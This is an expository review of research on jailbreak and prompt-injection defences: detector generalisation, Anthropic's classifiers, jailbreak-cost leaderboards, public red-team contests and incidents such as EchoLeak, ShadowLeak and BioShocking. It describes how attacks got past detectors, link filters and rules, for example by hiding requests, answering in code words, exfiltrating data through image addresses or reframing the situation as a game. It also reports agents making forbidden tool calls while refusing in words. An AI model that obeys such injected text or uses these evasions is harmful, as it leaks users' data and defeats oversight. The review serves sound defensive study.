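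The owner of an inbox would notice the difference, even though an AUC of 0.912 may still sound good. One of the datasets contains ordinary office emails from the energy company Enron. The detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of these when it had trained on other Enron emails, but 17% when it had not. It also caught only 71% of the attacks from the email contest when its training data included no attacks from that contest.

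Part of the problem may be that 11 of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so a detector can score well by recognising which dataset a text came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. But when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to act as shortcuts, the AUC barely changed, because other features made up for them. Seven standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight, changed performance on unfamiliar data by −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points.

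Existing products also did poorly on the same material. Protect AI's detector flagged only 4.2% of harmless texts but caught 8% of indirect prompt injections. Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, but is frank about the failures of the paper's own detector. Fomin also notes that unfamiliar data is an easier test than an attacker who is trying to evade the detector.

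Some detectors do carry over to new attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes one that detects attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four families of attack out of training in turn, and the detector still caught 99.98% of the missing family on average, with no false alarms. All these attacks have the same goal, which probably gives the detector a stable pattern to learn. Attempts to misuse an email assistant have much less in common.

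*AlignSentinel* (2026) makes the broader claim that a detector trained on the paper's own eight-domain benchmark transfers well to two other benchmarks. The detector missed only slightly more attacks when they were optimised against it. However, that optimisation used gradients, and a search by a capable language model might find attacks that the detector misses more often.

### The same defence on another model or in another language

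*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of jailbreaks, lists 20 defences and classifies ten as model-independent. These ten are eight filters on prompts or answers, a safety reminder in the model's instructions, and a method that steers the model's choice of words. The review classifies all seven defences that retrain the model as model-specific.

The classification shows whether a defence can be moved to another model, but not how well it will work there. Xu and colleagues tested five defences against 13 jailbreak methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured the share of previously successful attacks that each defence stopped, so a fall in the attack success rate from 60% to 15% counts as 75%. The table shows their results averaged over the 13 methods.

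| Defence | How it works | Model-independent? | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | Classifies prompts from a model's internal activity | Yes | 88% | 92% |
| Circuit Breakers | Retrains the model | No | 71% | 77% |
| LlamaGuard | Uses a separate model as a detector | Yes | 69% | 58% |
| Aligner | Rewrites the model's answers | Yes | 45% | 39% |
| SelfReminder | Adds a safety reminder to the instructions | Yes | 31% | 91% |

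SelfReminder is the easiest of the five defences to install on another model, but its results changed the most between models. Xu and colleagues suggest that a reminder can only reinforce safety training the model already has, and that Mistral has less of it. Circuit Breakers must be trained into each model separately, but its average result was similar on Llama and Mistral. Averages also hide large differences between attacks. LlamaGuard eliminated 90% of one jailbreak method's successes on Mistral and 22% on Llama.

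The effectiveness of defences against prompt injection also varies between models. In Li and colleagues' tests, Spotlighting cut attack success from 11.9% to 3.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but raised it from 11.9% to 14.9% on Llama 3.3 70B. The differences are even larger for detectors that use a model's internal activity. Fomin found that, on one dataset it had not been trained on, the same kind of classifier caught 98.9% of attacks when applied to Llama 3.1 8B and none when applied to Qwen-3.5-2B.

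There is much less evidence on languages. One of the 13 attack methods that Xu and colleagues tested, MultiJail, exploits weaknesses in how models handle different languages. Without a defence, it worked about half the time on both Mistral and Llama. Hidden State Guard, the best defence on average, eliminated only 20% of MultiJail's successful attacks on Mistral and 49% on Llama, while SelfReminder eliminated 78% and 95%. Language may not be the whole explanation, because Hidden State Guard also did badly against an attack that spreads its request over several turns of conversation. But an operator who had tested Hidden State Guard only on single prompts in English would have thought it nearly perfect, because it eliminated at least 96% of successful attacks from each of the other 11 methods.

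### New tasks for agents

A defence for agents can score well by relying on patterns in the test tasks as well as in the attacks. For example, if the test emails and web pages never contain a useful instruction, a detector can score well by discarding everything that looks like an instruction. Li and colleagues therefore designed AgentDyn so that every task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page telling the customer to log in first. Every task also requires the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds.

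The table gives their results for several defences. All ran on GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, which is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
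| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

Most of the low attack success rates came from agents that did hardly any work. PIGuard treated helpful instructions as attacks. CaMeL, which follows a fixed plan, completed no tasks with any of the four models. Progent had done well on AgentDojo, but its permissions became less accurate with more tools and longer tasks, and it ended up blocking almost every useful tool. DRIFT also plans first, but it remained somewhat useful because it can revise its rules along the way.

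Benign utility alone can be misleading. For example, PromptGuard 2 seemed not to reduce the agent's utility when there was no attack, but when it detected an injection, it discarded the whole email or page, including the content the agent needed.

Meta SecAlign carried over best to AgentDyn. Attacks on it succeeded more often there than on AgentDojo, where the rate was 1.9%, but it still completed about as many tasks as an unprotected GPT-4o. It had almost no resistance to the search attack in Nasr and colleagues' experiment, so a defence that transfers reasonably well to new tasks can still transfer very badly to new attacks. Li and colleagues used only one well-known static attack on AgentDyn. They also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which rules out the approvals some designs depend on.

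Using *PIArena*, a platform for comparing defences against prompt injection, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) likewise found that leading defences generalise poorly across tasks. The defences had particular trouble when the attacker's task resembled the user's, as with a false bill.

### From refusing in words to refusing in actions

Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful requests in conversation, and an agent may not apply that training when it uses tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models simulated tools for jobs such as handling patient records, and asked them to do forbidden things with those tools. All six sometimes made the forbidden tool call and then refused in their written reply. This still happened 219 times, or in at most about one attack run in twenty, when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised.

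A reader of the conversation would count those runs as successful refusals. The share of runs without a forbidden call also varied with the wording of the developer's instructions, by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the transfer more directly on five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote one version of each harmful request for ordinary chat and others for an agent with tools. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool version. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-14B both refused about three-quarters of the requests in chat, but 23% of those Llama refused led to unsafe calls, compared with 52% for Qwen. The tool versions named the tools to use, so some of the difference between the chat and tool results may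 come from the wording rather than the tools themselves.

Command R 7B had the lowest rate because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe. A more capable version that used its tools more often could easily look worse on the same test.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. Earlier research had linked refusal to a pattern of internal activity, and in four of the five models this pattern was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. Strengthening the pattern further stopped nearly all unsafe calls, but it also blocked legitimate ones or spoiled the model's output.

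Adding a safety reminder to the instructions had similarly uneven effects. It reduced the rate of unsafe calls after a refusal in chat from 25% to 3% on Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% on Mistral 7B.

When Cartagena and Teixeira blocked forbidden tool calls with rules outside the model, all six models leaked less information. The models attempted forbidden calls just as often, so the protection lasts only as long as the rules cover every tool the agent can use.

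## Outside tests and public contests on deployed models

Leading developers usually protect their chatbots with several defences at once. They train the model to refuse certain requests and add detectors that check the user's messages and the model's answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how some developers also look for malicious users and ban them, or pay outsiders to report jailbreaks so that they can be fixed. Most of the experiments with adaptive attackers tested one defence at a time, often on a small model, so they are weak evidence about how well such a combination works.

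### How Anthropic builds its detectors

Anthropic has published more than most developers about its detectors. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors designed to stop universal jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper focuses on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice may not notice a wrong answer. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The paper offers a calculation of this kind only as an illustration, and a real attacker could retry a failed step or look it up elsewhere.

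Anthropic makes the detectors in four steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules in plain English about what to block and what to allow. The rules for chemistry block advice on purifying restricted chemicals, for example, but allow explanations of high-school chemistry.
2. A language model with no refusal training writes requests and answers for every category in the rules, both harmful and harmless.
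3. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and disguises them with known jailbreaks. Another model invents further attacks.
4. Anthropic trains two language models on the results, along with ordinary harmless text. One judges the user's prompt and the other judges the answer.

After each token the model writes, the output detector estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer once that estimate passes a threshold. It therefore has to recognise a harmful answer from its opening, before the user has read the rest. One high estimate is enough to stop an answer for good, so later in training the researchers increasingly scored the detector on its highest estimate so far.

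When a new threat appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples. The method can therefore cover many subjects, as long as someone can write down what to forbid in each.

### The first version under attack

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, but no reported jailbreak got answers to all ten questions.

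Nine of the reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions, and a jailbreak that works on most forbidden requests is universal in the usual sense. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. They argue that many successful reports exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the right details. When they required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five questions.

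One apparent success came from a programming mistake rather than a misclassification by the detectors. The system sent up to 128 more tokens after the output detector had flagged an answer.

The detectors reduced attack success much more than refusal training did. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% of the time against one trained to refuse. An input detector cut this to 2%, and adding the output detector cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low because many participants had disguised their questions so heavily that even the model with no safety training failed to answer the real question.

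The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no company would have released it. The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that differed from those in its training data, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. But software had assembled those attempts in advance, and no human attackers targeted this version. The paper's good evidence from human attackers therefore applies only to the prototype, and its evidence for the practical version is weaker.

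### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed a weakness in having one detector for prompts and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could scatter a request through a long harmless text, which the input detector missed. They could also get the model to answer in code words, and the output detector was not given the prompt that explained them. Glukhov and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure in their theoretical argument about encoded outputs.

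Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions without them, but only 32.3% and 49% under two disguises the researchers tried. The researchers worry that attackers will find other disguises that impair the model less.

Anthropic's remedy is an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the pair of classifiers it replaced, so the researchers put a cheaper detector in front of it that passes on only suspicious conversations. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for biology, but its first detector checks only the topic.

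In the final version, the cheap detector is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers from the model's own internal activity. The model has already computed those numbers, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sent about 5.5% of conversations to a separate language model, and the system then combined the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × language model's score

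The combination works well because the probe and the language model tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four systems. In it, "serious weakness" means an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Red-teaming attempts | Computing cost relative to the old pair | Ordinary requests refused |
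|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output detectors | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap detector, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the evidence on security is weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in the final version in 198,000 attempts. At the old pair's rate they would have found about four, but the difference could be partly luck. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, so reading both sides of the conversation probably helps. The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems, and the questions and prizes also changed between tests.

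Nobody in the bounty programme answered all eight questions on the final version, in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody did so on the previous version either, which used the low-compute detector and the exchange classifier. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that previous version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A similar group might well find them for the final version too.

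These tests leave out account bans. Participants could keep trying after the system blocked them, whereas a real attacker who triggered the detectors thousands of times would risk losing their account. The attacker might open new accounts, though, and there is little public evidence on how much bans slow attackers down.

### What government testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems since 2023. It found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. So none of the layered defences it tested was universal across attacks.

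Breaking deployed systems has nevertheless become much harder in some cases. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024–2025, using requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known jailbreak. Breaking the later one took more than 7 hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort. The institute credits additional layers of defence, including Anthropic's detectors and OpenAI's training of models to reason about its safety rules.

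A single pair of systems can't show how fast defences are improving in general. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. Even on the same model, it was often much easier to get help with other kinds of harm than with biological misuse, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak at all. Developers build some detectors for a single subject, so a result for biology doesn't carry over to fraud or cyberattacks.

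More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the models in a public contest on agents, the institute found that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to exploit if it can interpret a language or code that its detector cannot. The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort developers put into building and testing their defences.

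### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has tried to measure this effort in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared flagship models from four developers in July 2026. The researchers collected 67 techniques, such as fictional settings and ways of encoding text, from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations were possible. They tried 1,000 random ones and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

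They tested each combination on harmful requests in five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They started with eight requests in each subject. If the combination succeeded on at least half, they tried another 24, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tried the full set of 72. They counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any one subject.

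| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The $58 is an average, the amount spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and some of the 63 may be minor variations on each other. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tries one combination at a time, drops it if it fails on a few requests, and tests it on about a hundred more if it looks promising. The expected cost is then roughly:

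cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

After correcting for near-duplicates, this came to $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the subject. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore wrongly claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every subject.

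The figure of $14,000 comes from a statistical rule. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would succeed, so an attacker should expect to try several hundred before finding one that works. A longer test with no successes would have given a higher figure for the same model. The technical report gives the same minimum, $14,200, for Grok 4.5 on biology as for Claude Fable 5 on everything, but the two aren't necessarily equally secure on biology.

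All these prices are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. They may also be somewhat too high, because the automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked. The researchers didn't assess whether the harmful answers were correct.

A bigger limitation is that every attack was static. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which learn from a model's replies, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break defences that had performed extremely well against static ones, so the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are only modest evidence of security. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's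 *AISN #76*, the US government had restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June over a cybersecurity jailbreak. FAR.AI tested the model after the fix.

The random search found fewer jailbreaks than the expert did, but on Grok and Gemini it pointed to the same weak subjects, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore use it to choose which subjects to test more closely. The results also show that a newer model can improve in only one subject. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four subjects.

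### A shared floor

FAR.AI used the test to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques reliably gets help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, though it may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Developers can meet the standard using only kinds of defence that other developers have described publicly and already use, so a model that fails lacks protection its developer could have provided.

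The case for a common standard is that an attacker refused by one model can try another. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. It would also help with NIST's goal of making attacks take more resources than attackers have, which requires a way to measure the resources an attack takes.

Other organisations now publish their own comparisons. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026 tests on chemical weapons, this was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 44% chance of at least one success against Gemini 4 Neon and a 13% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on 1 December, also measures whether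 models still answer harmless requests, which FAR.AI's prices do not measure.

These results are hard to compare because each organisation counts something different. Anthropic looks for a universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer every question, while FAR.AI requires answers to only three-quarters. Anthropic's tests count a jailbreak as a serious weakness if it works on at least six of eight questions, or three-quarters, so FAR.AI might have called some of those weaknesses universal jailbreaks. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale takes into account how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

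### Public contests on agents

FAR.AI tested models that could only chat. The largest public tests of agents are contests run by Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to produce forbidden behaviour in 22 models across 44 simulated jobs. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour.

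Participants could use jailbreaks or prompt injections. Prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and jailbreaks in 5.7%. The success rate per attempt was lower, at about 3.4% (62,000 of 1.8 million attempts).

Many of the attacks also worked on other models. The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. With one attempt per job, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of jobs. With ten attempts, most models broke them in nearly every job. The replays also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Models from the same developer tended to have the same weaknesses.

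*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest that covered only prompt injection, in which attackers also had to keep the user from noticing. In one task, a hostile email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In total, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

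Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5%. Still, across some 12,000 attempts, participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 tasks that counted. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate on every model, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

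These rates are lower than in the earlier contest, but the two contests differ too much to show how far models have improved. In the later one, attackers had to hide what they had done, and the tasks were new. The attackers also had advantages that a real attacker would usually lack, such as seeing the whole conversation before writing the attack. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to attack. When attacks were replayed on Kimi K2, 35% succeeded without reasoning and 30% with it.

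Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks to see whether they worked on other models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who breaks the best-defended model can therefore reuse many of the same attacks on other models. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks from a weak one may overestimate the strong model's robustness. Replayed attacks transferred much less often in Jain and colleagues' simulated jobs, so these rates probably depend on the kind of attack and task.

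One group of 63 almost identical attacks, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 tasks and on nine models. The researchers think this suggests a weakness in how language models learn to follow instructions, and they recommend designs that keep untrusted text from controlling an agent's actions.

Capability was again only weakly related to security. The correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its attack success rate was −0.31 (R² of about 0.10). With only 13 models, this could easily be chance. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, however, attacks succeeded less often against larger models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus.

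Gray Swan repeated the contest several times up to August 2026. These contests give models simulated jobs, so they don't show how well a finished product would resist attacks with all its defences in place. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a newer three-week contest in which people attack production agents.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer can put detectors around a model only while it runs the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can run a copy without detectors or an account the developer could ban. The UK AI Security Institute adds that people can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that the developer can't repair copies it no longer controls.

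Refusal training can be weak even before anyone removes it. In *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), attackers with little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time in every subject against the downloadable model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A public jailbreak for the previous version worked unchanged. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

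Protecting hosted models may therefore only delay misuse until a downloadable model can do the same things. The UK AI Security Institute still thinks this delay is valuable because it gives society time to prepare. For example, if a hosted model becomes good at finding security flaws, software companies have some time to fix their products before everyone has an unguarded model with the same ability.

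A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing harmful material from its training data. This change stays with every copy of the model, unlike a detector. The UK AI Security Institute has seen early evidence that this filtering can stop a model from learning harmful skills while leaving useful ones intact, but is unsure how precise and effective it can be in practice.

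It will probably work less well for hacking than for subjects that depend more on specialised facts. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and problem-solving, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for legitimate work. People who have the weights could also train the missing material back in, or give it to the model in documents.

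## Incidents and what they show

Cases from real products provide some of the evidence missing from contests with simulated jobs. A single case proves a failure is possible, and several similar ones suggest a common cause. They are much weaker evidence about which defences work, because an attack that a filter stops rarely becomes news. In most of the best-documented cases, the attackers were security researchers running controlled tests.

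### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, answers questions by searching the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chat history and giving whatever looks relevant to a language model. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending one email. The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, only ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. The model then followed the attacker's instructions and put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. When the victim's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information to the attacker.

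Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so it might have seemed unable to pass anything to an outsider. Microsoft also had three defences in place, each of which failed for a different reason:

- A detector screened incoming text for prompt injections. It missed this one because the email read like a request to the employee who received it and never mentioned an AI.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but not an alternative one.
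- The browser loaded images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch material from any other address on request.

The last two are ordinary software mistakes. The first is harder to fix, because a colleague could have written everything in the email. Ravia considers such cases "inherently difficult" to detect, though not impossible, and Aim sells a product meant to detect them.

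Microsoft finished its repair in May 2025, about four months after Aim reported the problem. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft now strips embedded images and the alternative kind of link from incoming outside mail. This local fix closes one route for leaking data but leaves the model as easy to fool as before. Microsoft also reportedly lets organisations stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. That is far more general, because an email that Copilot never reads can't mislead it, but it makes Copilot less useful to anyone whose customers write to them.

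Only researchers are known to have carried out the EchoLeak prompt injection attack, and Microsoft said that it affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling it the first known case of a prompt injection that caused concrete data theft in a production system. Willison described it as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products, all of which had what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out.

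A similar attack, called ShadowLeak, later worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a hostile email made the agent look for sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The attack succeeded every time in repeated tests. Microsoft's repairs to links and images would not have prevented it, because this agent could browse the web by itself. A design that tracks data flow, such as CaMeL, might have stopped both attacks, but only if its policy writers had realised that loading an image or opening a web page can send data to an outsider.

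### A forged click and a fictional game

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's models act in a user's browser, including on sites where the user has already logged in. In July 2026, Manifold Security published a way for another extension to start its built-in tasks, and The Hacker News (2026) confirmed the problem by inspecting the code. There are nine of these tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. A task starts when someone clicks a particular button on Claude's website, but the extension did not check whether the click came from a person or a script. A rogue extension with access to that website could forge the click. By default, the user must approve the task before it reads anything. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the task runs without approval.

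Anthropic had already tried to fix an earlier version of this weakness. In the spring, the security company LayerX had shown that other extensions could give Claude any instruction, and Anthropic responded by restricting them to the nine tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* explains that this didn't restrict which extensions could make requests. Manifold says that one line of code rejecting scripted clicks would stop the forged click. It reported the flaw on 21 May, and Anthropic still hadn't added that line by 14 July, eight releases later.

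The attack worked whether the extension was using Opus, Sonnet or Fable. Better training wouldn't have helped, because the model was carrying out a task that Anthropic had written. The proposed fix would also work with any model, and it doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. Like a parameterised query, it would completely fix one flaw, but it wouldn't protect against instructions hidden in a web page or an email.

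LayerX disclosed an attack called BioShocking earlier that month. PointGuard AI's *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* describes how a single web page led six AI browsers to treat their situation as a game in which their usual rules did not apply. The browsers then copied the user's login details and sent them to the attacker. The attack needed no ordinary software bug. The browsers' developers had relied on the model to follow its rules regardless of any claims on a page about its situation. The simulation attacks in Gray Swan's contest had exposed a similar weakness.

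OpenAI fixed its Atlas browser, Anthropic's patch reportedly failed, Perplexity declined to act, and three smaller companies didn't reply. The Atlas fix may cover only the game used in the attack, since blocking one game doesn't make a model resist every page that redefines its situation. Finding out would require testing Atlas with other fictional settings.

### Whether the cases share one flaw

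The forged click was one of four weaknesses in AI agents that researchers published within about ten days. Constantin (2026) argued in *AI agent security* that all four had the same underlying flaw, which the security company Adversa AI summarised as the lethal trifecta. The trifecta describes EchoLeak and ShadowLeak well, but it doesn't fit the forged click, so the argument is wrong about at least one of the four. Manifold classified the forged click as an indirect prompt injection, but none of the attacker's text reaches the model, because the attacker could only choose among prompts that Anthropic had written.

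A looser version of the claim is more plausible. LayerX described the earlier extension flaw as a confused-deputy problem, the term David C uses for language models. The term fits every case here, since each program used its owner's privileges on behalf of somebody else. But it is too general to identify what a developer should repair. One extra line of code would stop the forged click, while nobody knows a complete fix for models being misled by web pages. The term is more useful for limiting damage, because an attacker who fools an assistant can't make it leak an inbox it has no access to.

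### How often attacks happen

Similar failures have kept appearing. In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described attacks by the security company Zenity on Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas, using emails and posts on X. Zenity had told the developers about the weaknesses months earlier, but they were still there. In one demonstration, the user only had to ask Claude to summarise their inbox. Notebookcheck reports that a single email written for the attack then led Claude to hand over the inbox's contents and share the user's entire Google Drive with the attacker, who also took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. This worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting, so approval requests are weaker protection than they appear.

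Security companies choose which products to attack and have little reason to publicise attacks that fail. A University of Washington study is more informative because it reports how many products were tested as well as how many failed. The researchers examined seven popular browsers with built-in agents and found that four opened ways around the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading another's data. They successfully attacked ChatGPT Atlas and found the conditions for similar attacks in the other three of those four browsers.

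The four-out-of-seven figure counts vulnerable products. It doesn't measure how many people have lost data, or how likely an inbox owner is to receive a hostile email this year. EchoLeak has no known victims, which is reassuring, but victims of this kind of attack can be hard to find. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing.

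The company that runs an assistant can better measure attacks, but it might count hostile texts on the web, hostile texts that its agents read, or cases in which an agent obeyed one. The first number could rise steeply while the last stayed at zero. A low number of successful attacks wouldn't show that a particular defence was responsible, since the attackers may have been careless or uninterested. To credit the defence, the company would have to switch it off and rerun the attacks it recorded.

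### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The most disruptive case of 2026 involved a jailbreak that apparently harmed no one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with detectors meant to block dangerous requests about hacking. It also gave a few trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days after Fable's release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling the models for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

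The government had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that this gave attackers nothing new. In the company's tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others could check it using the publicly available models it named.

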